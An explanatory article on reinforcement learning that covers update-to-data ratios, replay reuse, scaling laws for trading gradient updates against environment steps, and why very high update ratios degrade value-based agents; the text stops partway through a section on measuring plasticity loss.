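# Trading computation for environment interaction in reinforcement learning

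## Environment steps, gradient updates and the ratio between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The environment can be a video game, a physics simulator, or a real robot arm and a table of objects. For a language model, it can be a set of mathematics problems whose answers are checked automatically.

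Training requires both interaction with an environment and computation. Every action takes time, and on a robot it also wears out hardware. Most of the computation goes into adjusting a neural network to fit what the agent has experienced. Up to a point, an agent can take fewer actions if it uses more computation, because it can go back over old experience and learn more from it.

### One cycle of learning

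The trade of computation for interaction is easiest to see in an agent that learns a value function, a network Q(s, a) that predicts the future reward after action a in state s. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, typically a little below 1, so later rewards count for less in the prediction.

In one environment step, the policy picks an action a in state s, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. The agent stores the record (s, a, r, s′), called a sample or transition, in a replay buffer. The buffer normally has a fixed size, and once it is full each new sample overwrites the oldest. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues note in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) that later work often keeps the capacity of one million samples chosen for DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games in 2015.

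Then the agent learns. It draws a batch of B samples from the buffer, in the simplest case at random with equal probabilities, and for each of them computes the temporal-difference (TD) error:

TD error = r + γ Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here a′ is an action that the current policy picks in s′, and Q̄ is an older copy of the value network, the target network. The expression r + γ Q̄(s′, a′) is the target: one real reward plus the network's own guess about everything after it. Suppose the network predicted 9 for the stored action, the reward was 1, the guess for the next state is 10 and γ is 0.99. The target is then 10.9 and the TD error 1.9, so the old prediction was too low. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, write the loss as the average of the squared errors:

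L(θ) = E[(r + γ Q̄(s′, a′) − Q_θ(s, a))²]

where θ stands for the parameters of the value network. One gradient update moves θ a small distance in the direction that lowers L. The agent also adjusts its policy towards actions that the value network rates highly. Rybkin and colleagues follow the standard practice of doing this once per new sample, however many updates the value network receives, so a count of updates usually means updates to the value network.

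This cycle does not fix the number of updates per action. An agent can update eight times after every action, or act a thousand times between updates. More updates can help because TD learning is slow to carry information about a reward back to earlier actions. If the only reward in a task comes after the tenth action, the first update that uses it corrects the value of the tenth action alone. The next can correct the ninth, and so on back to the start. This order is less strict with a network that generalises across states, because correcting one value also changes others. All of these updates can use samples already in the buffer.

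The agent described so far is off-policy, meaning it learns from samples that older versions of its policy produced. An on-policy agent does not keep a store of old samples. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm, collects a batch of samples with the current policy, makes the actions that turned out well more likely, and then discards the batch, because the update estimates how a small change to the current policy would change its reward, and samples from another policy bias that estimate. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's account of an agent for a team video game, describes the ideal as using samples that come from exactly the current policy, each for only one update.

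In practice, an on-policy algorithm can train on each batch more than once. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the DreamerV3 agent, compared it with PPO agents that made three passes over each batch before discarding it.

Old samples affect the TD error less. The stored r and s′ record how the environment responds to action a in state s, regardless of which policy chose a. The current policy chooses the next action a′ anew each time the error is computed.

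### Counting updates, reuse and staleness

The update-to-data ratio, written σ, is the number of gradient updates per environment step. Many papers call it the replay ratio. DQN makes one update every four steps, so its σ is 0.25.

The reuse count is the average number of times a sample enters a training batch. Over N environment steps, an agent makes σN updates and draws B samples for each, so it draws each of the N samples σB times on average. With σ = 1 and a batch size of 512, a sample therefore enters about 512 batches, although the agent makes only one update per step. The reuse count can fall as σ rises if the batch size shrinks enough. Rybkin and colleagues tried σ from 1 to 8 and batch sizes from 32 to 512 on simulated control tasks. An agent with σ = 8 and a batch size of 32 makes eight times as many updates per step as one with σ = 1 and a batch size of 512, but its reuse count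 is half as large, at 256.

Staleness is the number of updates the policy has received since it generated a sample. Fedus and colleagues call this the age of a transition. In a full buffer, the age of the oldest sample is σ times the buffer's capacity, which is 250,000 updates for DQN. Samples are far less stale in on-policy methods. One experiment in *Sampler Replay* (2026), on reinforcement learning for small language models, generates 64 batches at a time and then makes 64 updates, so the samples are between 0 and 63 updates stale. Even at that level, neither of the two methods tested learned a number puzzle without an added correction for staleness. OpenAI's Dota 2 team also found that greater staleness slowed learning significantly. Their system sent game data in chunks of about 30 seconds of play, and the round trip from new parameters to new training data took only one or two minutes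 in a training run of several weeks.

Published figures need care because papers count interaction in different units. Atari agents commonly repeat each chosen action for four frames, and some papers count frames while others count decisions. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. This amounts to 100,000 decisions, and therefore 100,000 environment steps, since a step is one recorded action.

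The ratio also has more than one definition. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* gives DreamerV3's "replay ratio" on Atari as 32, counting samples trained on per sample collected, which is the reuse count. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.0625 for its agent, DAE, on the same games, counting updates per environment step. DreamerV3's batches hold 1,024 samples, so it makes one update every 32 steps, half DAE's rate, even though its reported ratio is 512 times as large. On-policy work often reports passes over a batch ("epochs") instead, and each pass may contain several updates.

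Converted to common units, some published settings look like this:

| Set-up | Ratio as reported | σ | Samples per batch | Reuse count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, as compared with DreamerV3 | 3 epochs | about 1/683 | 2,048 | 3 |
| DreamerV3 on Atari | 32 | 1/32 | 1,024 | 32 |
| DAE on Atari | 0.0625 | 1/16 | 512 | 32 |
| Parallel robot simulator, highest σ and largest batch that Rybkin and colleagues tried | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 8,192 | 8 |
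| Simulated control, σ = 1 with large batches | 1 | 1 | 512 | 512 |

Half of the 32 uses listed for DAE only supply context for the network's memory, so its effective reuse is nearer 16. The σ values span a factor of about a thousand, while the reuse values span a factor of less than two hundred, and the rows rank differently in the two columns.

An average reuse count also hides how unevenly the reuse falls. Fu, Rybkin and Kumar (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Value-Based RL*, work through a typical case from simulated robotics. The agent starts with 5,000 seed samples in its buffer, trains with a batch size of 512 at one update per step, and continues until it has collected a million samples. When the buffer holds t samples, each of them has an expected 512/t places in the next batch. A seed sample is in the buffer from the beginning, so its expected number of uses is

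512 × (1/5,001 + 1/5,002 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 512 × (ln 1,000,000 − ln 5,000) ≈ 2,700.

The same sum gives about 355 uses for a sample collected halfway through the run, and almost none for the last samples. Only samples from roughly the first 368,000 steps reach the average of 512. If the buffer keeps every sample and sampling is uniform, the samples from the agent's earliest and least skilled behaviour are therefore used most often.

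For contrast, Fu and colleagues cite research on language models, where training on the same data more than about four times yields diminishing returns. A language model in pretraining predicts a fixed text, so the right answer is the same on every pass. In TD learning, the target includes the network's own current estimate, so the 2,700th visit to a sample poses a somewhat different problem from the first. This is a reason to expect more benefit from repetition in TD learning, but it does not guarantee that several hundred repetitions are harmless.

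### Early work

The idea of using computation to speed up learning goes back to the early 1990s. Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, learns a model of its environment and practises on the model between real actions. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton compared agents that took 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for each real one in a small maze. The agent that took 100 had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through its second trip, it already had a policy for a large part of the maze, while the agent without imagined steps had learned only the last move before the goal. In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) called it "wasteful" to use an experience once and throw it away, since some experiences are rare and others are hard to obtain,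 and proposed experience replay instead. Lin's simulated agent hunted for food and dodged enemies on a grid, and after each game it replayed a handful of its 100 most recent games. It learned much faster with replay, but its final performance was about the same. Lin regarded the stored experiences as a model of the environment that doesn't have to be learned, and warned that replaying them as often as possible would over-train the network. In *Prioritized Sweeping: Reinforcement Learning with Less Data and Less Time*, Moore and Atkeson (1993) used past experience to decide which value estimates most needed revision and spent computation on those first.

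In *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier conference paper on the same algorithm, Moore and Atkeson measured how many real actions extra computation could save. Their agents had to move a rod through a maze of obstacles, and they raised the number of value updates allowed per real action from 100 to 2,000. An improved version of Dyna then needed 21,000 actions instead of 55,000, while its running time rose from 1,500 to 2,900 seconds. Prioritized sweeping went only from 14,000 actions to 13,500, because 100 updates per action had already extracted nearly all the information in its samples. Dyna's running time therefore rose by roughly 0.04 seconds for each action saved, which is worthwhile on a robot that takes a second per action but not in a simulator that runs thousands of steps a second.

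Such a comparison requires a fixed level of performance, since an agent that takes fewer steps but ends up worse has saved nothing. It also requires a fixed value of δ, which converts environment steps into the same unit as computation. Fu and colleagues write the total budget as C + δD, where C is the computation and D is the number of environment steps needed to reach the chosen performance. Raising σ reduces D along a curve that Rybkin and colleagues fit with a power law above a fixed minimum. But the total number of updates is σ times D, so doubling σ leaves it unchanged only if D falls by half. If D falls by less, the total number of updates rises. The remaining question is how many environment steps an extra update saves at fixed performance.

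## How much data an extra update saves

Rybkin and colleagues measured this saving directly. They trained agents at several values of σ and recorded how many environment steps each needed to reach a fixed return, the total reward in an episode. The number of steps fell as σ rose, steeply at first and then less and less, and they fitted it with a formula that has three constants:

D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α

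D_min is the number of steps the agent would still need with unlimited updates. The other term is the part of the requirement that extra updates can remove. It equals β^α at σ = 1, and each doubling of σ divides it by 2^α, so a doubling removes half of it when α = 1 and about 38% when α = 0.7. Two intuitions motivated the formula: more updates get more value out of each sample, and every task has an intrinsic difficulty that requires a minimum number of samples.

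### Twelve tasks and three algorithms

The experiments covered 12 simulated tasks in three benchmarks, with a different algorithm for each benchmark. All three algorithms use TD learning.

- Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used method, trained on four OpenAI Gym tasks in which simulated bodies learn to run or walk. Its network had about 150,000 parameters.
- BRO ("Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic"), which has a larger and more modern network of 4.9 million parameters, trained on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC).
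- Parallel Q-Learning (PQL), designed for simulators that run many copies of a task at once, trained on a single IsaacGym task, pushing an object with a robot arm. Its network had 2 million parameters. The expense of these runs ruled out a second task.

The team had to find good settings for each σ before comparing values of σ. On DMC it searched over σ = 1, 2, 4 and 8, five batch sizes and four learning rates (the learning rate sets how far one update moves the parameters). It then fitted the best settings as functions of σ and used the fits to choose settings for two more values of σ, with ten random seeds per task. On OpenAI Gym it tried five learning rates, searched a grid of four σ values and three batch sizes, and again added two values of σ, with eight seeds per task. On IsaacGym it searched over four values of σ, five batch sizes and three learning rates with five seeds, then ran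 a second round with seven values of σ between 1/65,536 and 1/1,024.

Returns are noisy, so an agent may cross a threshold by luck and drop back below it. Rybkin and colleagues rescaled the returns to run from 0 to 1,000, averaged them over seeds, and replaced each averaged curve with the closest curve that never decreases. D is the point where this smoothed curve reaches the threshold, which is 800 for the main results. This measure does not penalize an agent for getting worse after it reaches the threshold.

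The fitted α is 0.74 on DMC, 0.69 on OpenAI Gym and 0.87 on IsaacGym. The fits for the first two benchmarks imply the following data requirements, as multiples of D_min:

| σ | Steps needed, DMC with BRO | Steps needed, OpenAI Gym with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 3.61 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.12 | 1.62 |

Going from one update per step to eight saves 28% of the environment steps on DMC and 55% on OpenAI Gym. It multiplies the total number of updates by 5.8 on DMC and 3.6 on OpenAI Gym. On DMC, the last doubling, from four to eight, saves less than 7% of the steps and requires 87% more updates. The tasks and the algorithm both differ between the columns, so the table cannot show which of them explains the larger savings on OpenAI Gym.

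### Why the best batch size and learning rate fall

The best batch size and learning rate both fall as the number of updates per step, σ, rises, so an agent that makes eight updates per step does worse with settings chosen for one than with settings chosen for eight. On DMC, the best batch size scales as σ^−0.47 and the best learning rate as σ^−0.26. On OpenAI Gym, the exponents are −0.33 and −0.30. For cheetah-run, a DMC task in which a two-legged body learns to run, the fits give a batch size of 560 and a learning rate of 0.000625 at σ = 1, and 208 and 0.000366 at σ = 8. On the IsaacGym task, the recommended batch size falls from 7,927 to 493 as σ rises 64-fold.

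The batches are smaller to limit overfitting, in which the value network fits new samples worse than those it has seen many times. To measure overfitting, Rybkin and colleagues compared the TD error on random samples from the buffer with the TD error on the 16 newest samples, which the network had hardly trained on. The gap widened as either σ or the batch size rose. Both changes raise the reuse count, so a smaller batch partly offsets the effect of a higher σ. In the cheetah-run example, the reuse count still triples, from 560 to about 1,660, but a fixed batch size would have multiplied it by eight.

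Lowering the learning rate addresses a different problem. An agent that makes many updates fits its current targets closely, although they will change as it learns. If earlier updates have pushed the parameters to large values, the network may have trouble fitting later targets, a form of plasticity loss. The parameter norm, which measures the overall size of the parameters, grew with both σ and the learning rate, so using a lower learning rate at high σ keeps it down.

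Rybkin and colleagues first tried two rules from supervised learning, where a network learns from fixed correct answers, and neither worked. One links the best batch size to the best learning rate, but their correlation on DMC was only 0.04. The other uses gradient noise to estimate a useful upper limit on batch size, but the estimate had little relation to the batch sizes that performed best. The best batch size and learning rate correlated more strongly with σ, at −0.40 and −0.46 respectively. These correlations are still moderate, so the fitted settings are better read as a trend than as precise recommendations.

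Later work supports the trend for batch size and suggests that its exact value matters little. *SLAC* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on real robots, cut the batch size from 256 to 64 at a high update-to-data ratio and found a significant improvement, although two more common remedies for overfitting had not helped. It attributed the improvement to noisier gradients, which help the network leave poor solutions early in training. A smaller batch also reduces data reuse, which could explain the result too. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed on DMC and on a benchmark of humanoid robots that the best batch size falls as σ rises. Using one batch size for all compute budgets required only about 3% more data on average than using the fitted batch sizes, but batches between 1/16 and 1/8 of the recommended size required about 52%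 more.

### The cost in computation

To count computation, Rybkin and colleagues multiply the number of samples the agent processes by the cost of processing one:

C(σ) = 10 · N · B(σ) · σ · D(σ)

N is the number of parameters and B(σ) is the best batch size at ratio σ. The agent makes σ·D(σ) updates, each on B(σ) samples, so the remaining factor, 10N, is the number of arithmetic operations per sample.

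The 10 comes from counting passes through the networks. A forward pass computes a network's output and takes about 2N operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass computes the gradient and takes about 4N. Updating the value network takes three forward passes and one backward pass, or about 3 × 2N + 4N = 10N operations. The TD error needs three forward passes because the policy picks the next action a′, the target network evaluates it, and the value network predicts the value of the stored action. The count assumes the policy and value networks are the same size. Training a language model on text takes one forward and one backward pass, which gives the more familiar factor of 6.

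The formula leaves out the policy updates, which take 12N operations per sample, because the agent updates the policy only once per environment step and the value network's updates account for most of the computation at high σ. At σ = 1, however, the policy updates account for more than half of the computation. Going from σ = 1 to σ = 8 on DMC multiplies computation by about 2.2 according to the formula, but by only about 1.1 when policy updates are included, because the agent takes fewer steps and therefore makes fewer policy updates, each on a smaller batch. Fu and colleagues instead update the policy σ times per step, so each sample takes 22N operations at every σ and the factor returns to 2.2.

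C(σ) is not a single power law. If the best batch size is B(σ) = (β_B/σ)^α_B, substituting it and the data law into the formula gives

C(σ) = 10 · N · β_B^α_B · [D_min · σ^(1−α_B) + β^α · σ^(1−α_B−α)]

The term with D_min is the computation used to train on the samples that the agent needs at any σ. It rises with σ, but more slowly than σ because the batches shrink. The term with β is the computation used to train on the additional samples needed because σ is finite. Raising σ means more training on each of these samples but fewer of them, so this term can rise or fall. The exponents of σ in the two terms are 0.53 and −0.21 on DMC, and 0.67 and −0.02 on OpenAI Gym. At high σ the first term dominates, and total computation grows roughly as σ raised to a power below 1.

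### The frontier between data and computation

Each value of σ determines the data D(σ) and the computation C(σ) needed to reach the chosen return, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. Where computation rises with σ, the curve is a Pareto frontier, meaning that an agent on it can use less of one resource only by using more of the other. A team that has measured the curve can use it to plan a training run in three ways.

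If computation is limited to C₀, the team minimizes data by choosing the largest σ for which C(σ) is at most C₀. D(σ) then gives the number of steps.

If the team can afford only D₀ environment steps, it wants the least computation that still reaches the return. Setting D(σ) equal to D₀ gives

σ = β / (D₀ − D_min)^(1/α)

and the computation is then 10 · N · B(σ) · σ · D₀. As D₀ approaches D_min, the required σ grows without limit. Below D_min, no value of σ is high enough.

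Often both resources take money or time, and neither has a fixed limit of its own. The team then has a total budget F = C + δD, where δ converts environment steps into the units of C, and wants the highest return within that budget. Each level of return has its own frontier, and higher returns have frontiers further out. All combinations of C and D with the same total lie on a straight line. The highest return within the budget is on the outermost frontier that this line touches, and the point of contact gives the best ratio, σ*. Predicting return directly from the budget would be simpler, but Fu and colleagues point out that changing how a task scores its rewards can make the return unpredictable without changing which policy is best.

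Rybkin and colleagues found that the best ratio, σ*, falls as a power of the budget, F, with an exponent of −0.53 on DMC and OpenAI Gym and −0.57 on IsaacGym. Increasing the budget tenfold lowers σ* by a factor of about 3.4 and, on DMC, roughly halves the ratio of spending on computation to spending on interaction. As the budget grows, a larger share of it should therefore go to new samples.

A similar pattern appears in training on text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) mapped how a language model's prediction error depends on computation and the amount of fresh text. With little of either, extra computation reduced the error far more than extra text did. As computation grew, it became best to increase both in proportion. After that, fresh text mattered most, and further computation brought diminishing returns.

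### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose α = 1, D_min = 100,000 and β = 400,000, so D(σ) = 100,000 + 400,000/σ. The number of updates is σ·D(σ) = 100,000σ + 400,000.

| σ | Environment steps | Updates | Extra updates per step saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | |
| 2 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 2 |
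| 8 | 150,000 | 1,200,000 | 8 |
| 16 | 125,000 | 2,000,000 | 32 |

The first doubling of σ saves two steps for every extra update, but the last requires 32 extra updates to save one step. Each doubling requires four times as many extra updates per saved step as the one before.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on δ. Let an update cost 1 and an environment step cost δ, and ignore changes in batch size. The total cost of reaching the target return is

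F(σ) = σ·D(σ) + δ·D(σ) = 100,000σ + 400,000 + 100,000δ + 400,000δ/σ

The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to σ is zero:

100,000 − 400,000δ/σ² = 0

σ* = √(δ × 400,000/100,000) = 2√δ

| Price of a step, δ | Best ratio, σ* | Environment steps | Updates | Total cost at σ* | Total cost at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2,100,000 | 420,000 | 441,000 | 505,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
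| 16 | 8 | 150,000 | 1,200,000 | 3,600,000 | 8,500,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 120,000 | 2,400,000 | 14,400,000 | 50,500,000 |

When a step costs a hundredth as much as an update, the agent should act five times between updates. When a step costs as much as a hundred updates, the agent should make 20 updates after every action, which brings the total cost to less than a third of what it would be with one update per action. Because σ* grows with the square root of δ, it varies by a factor of only 100 in the table, while δ varies by a factor of 10,000. The exact ratio is not critical either, since with δ = 16, choosing σ = 4 or σ = 16 instead of 8 raises the total cost by 11%.

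Rybkin and colleagues chose the relative weight of an environment step and an update to approximate running time, and their choices span an even wider range. A step counts as a little under half an update on DMC and a millionth of an update or less on IsaacGym.

For any curve with α = 1, the same derivation gives σ* = √(δβ/D_min), so doubling both β and D_min leaves σ* unchanged. In this simple model, σ* can fall with a growing budget at a fixed δ only if D_min grows faster than β as the target return rises. Faster growth in D_min would explain the result on large budgets, because D_min is the data that extra updates cannot remove, and it would make up a larger share of the data requirement at higher returns.

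### When more updates save both resources

When α is above 1, raising σ can reduce the total number of updates as well as the number of environment steps. For example, if the invented numbers stay the same but the removable part shrinks with the square of σ, then D(σ) = 100,000 + 400,000/σ². At σ = 1 the agent needs 500,000 steps and 500,000 updates. At σ = 2 it needs fewer of both, 200,000 steps and 400,000 updates. At σ = 4 it needs only 125,000 steps, but the number of updates is back to 500,000.

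In general, the number of updates is σ·D_min + β^α·σ^(1−α). If α is greater than 1, the term with β falls as σ rises, and the total is lowest at

σ = β · ((α − 1)/D_min)^(1/α)

Below this value of σ, raising σ reduces both environment steps and updates, so an agent should raise it even if environment steps are free. If α is 1 or less, every increase in σ requires more updates. All three fitted values of α are below 1, so saving steps always required more updates on these benchmarks.

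The answer changes if computation is measured in arithmetic operations and the batch shrinks as σ rises. One term in the computation then falls as σ rises whenever α + α_B is greater than 1. That sum is about 1.2 on DMC, 1.02 on OpenAI Gym and 1.5 on IsaacGym. On DMC, the fitted curve for the value network alone has its minimum near σ = 0.13, well below the grid that Rybkin and colleagues searched. Including the policy updates, which happen once per step, moves the minimum to a little above 2. Going from σ = 1 to σ = 2 would then save about 14% of the steps and 10% of the arithmetic. Where raising σ reduces both, the way to meet a generous data limit with the least arithmetic is to use fewer steps than the limit allows.

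This saving may not shorten running time. Graphics processors handle a batch's samples in parallel, so a batch of 200 can take almost as long as a batch of 500, which is why Fu and colleagues leave batch size out of their measure of computation. Running time depends mainly on the number of updates, which one agent has to make one after another, so the case for a free saving no longer holds.

### How far the law can be trusted

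Rybkin and colleagues tested their fits on runs they had held out. On OpenAI Gym they fitted the data law first without the two values of σ that needed the most computation, and then without the two that needed the most data. The prediction error was 7.8% in the first case and 10.6% in the second. They also fitted σ* on all three benchmarks without the two largest budgets and found that the fit extrapolated well to them. For this test they excluded σ = 8 on DMC, because BRO resets its network during training and the drop in return after each reset added noise. In a separate test on OpenAI Gym, the recommended batch sizes and learning rates did better than settings tuned at σ = 2 and reused at every σ, with the largest gains at high σ.

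These are good results for a small extrapolation. On DMC and OpenAI Gym the tested ratios span a factor of about 16 or 32, and the data law fits three constants to five or six values of σ. Such a curve can predict the data requirement well at nearby ratios and still be wrong about its limit. On OpenAI Gym the lowest fitted requirement on the grid, at σ = 8, is still 62% above the floor, D_min. Having many tasks adds less evidence than one might expect, because the DMC fit assumes that every task has the same curve up to a scale factor, which comes from the task's median data requirement. If one task had a high floor and another had almost none, the shared fit would hide the difference.

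Return may be a poor measure to use for such predictions. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted scaling laws for a different kind of agent in Starpilot and Craftax, two games with randomly generated levels. Its predictions held for runs with up to a hundred times as much computation. Elo scores, which rate agents by comparing them with one another as in chess, were much more predictable than average return. Rybkin and colleagues avoid predicting return from the budget, but their data law still depends on the step at which an agent's return crosses a threshold.

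The law has also not been derived from theory, and Rybkin and colleagues leave open whether it can be and whether another formula would fit better. This matters most for D_min, which they introduced as the intrinsic difficulty of the task. Each benchmark used a single algorithm at a single network size, so the experiments cannot separate what the task requires from what the algorithm requires. Fu and colleagues later varied the network size and added a term to the law that shrinks as the network grows. In a fit at a fixed size, that term is part of D_min. A larger network can therefore lower D_min even if the task stays the same, and a better algorithm might do so too. D_min limits what extra updates can achieve for a given agent, but it does not prove that the task cannot be learned from fewer samples.

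The formula also assumes that D(σ) always falls as σ rises, so an extra update can never increase the amount of data needed. In practice, too many updates can make an agent learn more slowly or stop improving, which the formula cannot describe with any values of α, β and D_min.

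## Why extra updates stop helping

Past some ratio, extra updates make many agents worse. In *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) found that the scores of plain SAC and DQN agents fell as σ rose. Researchers have blamed overestimated values, diverging values, overfitting to the replay buffer, plasticity loss and a bias towards early experience. These problems overlap and can cause one another, so the most useful experiments hold some of them fixed while varying the rest.

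### Overestimation

The policy learns to prefer actions with high estimated values, so it tends to pick actions whose values the network overestimates. The target is computed from these estimates, so it is too high as well.

Suppose a state offers two equally good actions, and every step gives a reward of 0.1 forever. With γ = 0.99, each action has a value of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Suppose the network estimates each value as 9 or 11, with equal probability and independently. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 9 only when both are 9, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is 10.5. Choosing the action with the higher estimate therefore adds a bias of 0.5.

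The bias then feeds back through the targets. If the estimates are already too high by b on average, and the network makes fresh errors of the same size each time it fits new targets, the new estimates will be too high by

b_new = γ(b + 0.5)

Starting from zero, the bias is about 0.5 after one round of targets, 4.7 after ten and 31 after a hundred. It levels off at 49.5, where the agent values a state worth 10 at almost 60. In practice, new samples counter the bias, because an agent that tries an overrated action sees what follows and lowers its estimate. This correction requires environment steps, and at a high σ the agent goes through more rounds of targets between steps, so more error can build up.

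SAC and many other algorithms train two value networks and use the lower of their estimates. In the example, adding a second network with independent errors changes the initial bias from +0.5 to −0.125. This replaces overestimation with a smaller underestimation, which can make an agent too cautious.

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested 64 variants of SAC on 14 tasks, at σ = 2 and σ = 16. They measured overestimation by comparing predicted values with the policy's actual returns. On both benchmarks, overestimation correlated with poor returns more strongly than any other measure did, except on the tasks with a simulated dog. Yet normalising the network's layers reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose. Overestimation therefore depends on how the network produces such large errors, as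 well as on picking the maximum of noisy estimates.

### Diverging values

The bias in the example levels off, but a value network's estimates can grow without limit because an update meant to correct one value also changes others.

Suppose a value function with a single parameter w assigns w to a stored action and 2w to the action that follows it. All rewards are 0, so both values should be 0. If w starts at 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and the TD error is 0.98, so the update raises w. This raises the target almost twice as much as the prediction, so the next TD error is larger. Samples of the second action would reveal the mistake, but the buffer may not contain any. A target network slows the growth of w but does not stop it.

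In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied divergence with a priming test, in which an agent makes many updates on a few samples before normal training begins. They collected 1,000 random samples on finger-spin, a DMC task, and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. The value estimates started at a reasonable level, then grew enormously, even for states and actions in the buffer. Agents that were primed for longer took longer to start learning afterwards.

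To find the trigger, Hussing and colleagues penalised the policy during priming for choosing actions unlike those in the buffer. The values still diverged, but much less, which suggests that the growth starts with wrong value estimates for untried actions. They also suspect the optimizer, Adam, because it carries momentum from past gradients into each new update. The evidence for this is weaker, because it shows only that Adam's internal statistics grew along with the values. Finally, they rescaled the output of the last hidden layer to length one, so that the earlier layers could no longer inflate the values. The values then stayed at a sensible scale through 100,000 updates of priming, and the agent began to learn as soon as normal training started.

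Priming is an artificial worst case, but values also diverge in ordinary training. On humanoid-run at σ = 32, the values of SAC agents diverged at arbitrary points in training. Hussing and colleagues conjecture that the cause is poor coverage of states and actions, not a small number of samples in itself. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the coverage problem with a toy task in which the buffer held actions from only part of the possible range, and one of the two reward peaks lay outside that part. A more random policy needs more value estimates where the network has no data, which can amplify the network's errors.

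Divergence is easy to recognise because the value estimates exceed the highest possible return. DMC rewards are at most 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted return cannot exceed 100. SAC's estimates also include a bonus for randomness, but an average in the thousands is still a clear sign of failure.

### Overfitting to the buffer

Overfitting could also explain the failures at high ratios. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this by ruling out other explanations. They trained new agents at σ = 1, 3, 9 and 20 on the samples that one successful SAC agent had collected on fish-swim, a DMC task. The new agents received these samples in their original order and collected none themselves, so poor exploration could not have harmed their learning. Agents with higher ratios still learned worse policies.

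The team then shuffled the samples before training, so that the mix of data no longer changed over time, but higher ratios still did worse. In a third test, they checked whether the network was overrating untried actions by comparing its value estimates for the policy's own actions with those for the actions in the data. On fish-swim, the gap between the two estimates stayed about the same while performance fell. On some other tasks, the gap changed along with performance, so overrating untried actions explains some of the failures but not all.

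The TD error on held-out samples, which the agent never trained on, followed the failures more closely. As σ rose, the TD error on the training samples fell, except at σ = 20, while the held-out error rose. Li and colleagues then checked how well each metric could pick the best of the four ratios during training. They ranked the picks by actual return, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst, so that random picks would average 2.5:

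| Metric used to choose σ | Average rank, fish-swim | Average rank, seven DMC tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out TD error | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| Gap between estimated and true value | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| Training TD error | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Gap between policy's and stored actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |

Held-out TD error is far ahead of the other metrics on fish-swim, which the team chose because high ratios hurt performance most there. Across all seven tasks, it leads the next metric by 0.09, and each metric's figure has a standard error of about 0.05. Held-out error is also harder to interpret than in supervised learning because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, bad estimates for untried actions distort the targets and can raise it too.

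Two studies improved agents by restricting what the network can learn. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze the value network's random initial weights and trained only a small correction to them, which lowered the network's loss and improved the policies. In *R2R2*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that high ratios also cause overfitting in the encoder, the part of the network that turns states into features, and that remedies for biased values do not fix this problem. At σ = 20, a penalty on redundant features raised the TD7 agent's score by about 22%. It also helped an agent that already had strong normalisation. These gains are consistent with overfitting being a cause, but restricting the network can help for other reasons.

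### Plasticity loss

Researchers usually look for plasticity loss, the declining ability to fit new targets, in three internal signs.

One reason extra updates stop helping is that the parameters grow. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that doubling the parameters in front of a normalisation layer leaves the layer's output unchanged but halves the gradient. A fixed learning rate therefore has less effect as the parameters grow, which means the effective learning rate falls. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) found that keeping it from falling too far reduces plasticity loss.

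Inactive units are another sign. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative, and a unit receives no gradient while its output is zero. A unit that outputs zero for almost every state is dormant. It contributes almost nothing and has little chance to recover. Researchers also track the feature rank, which is roughly the number of independent features in the last hidden layer. When the rank falls, states that need different values can end up with nearly the same features.

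Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity more directly. At intervals during training, they shifted the value network's current predictions by random amounts, used the results as targets, and trained the network on them for a fixed number of updates. Plasticity is the share of the initial loss that these updates remove:

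plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

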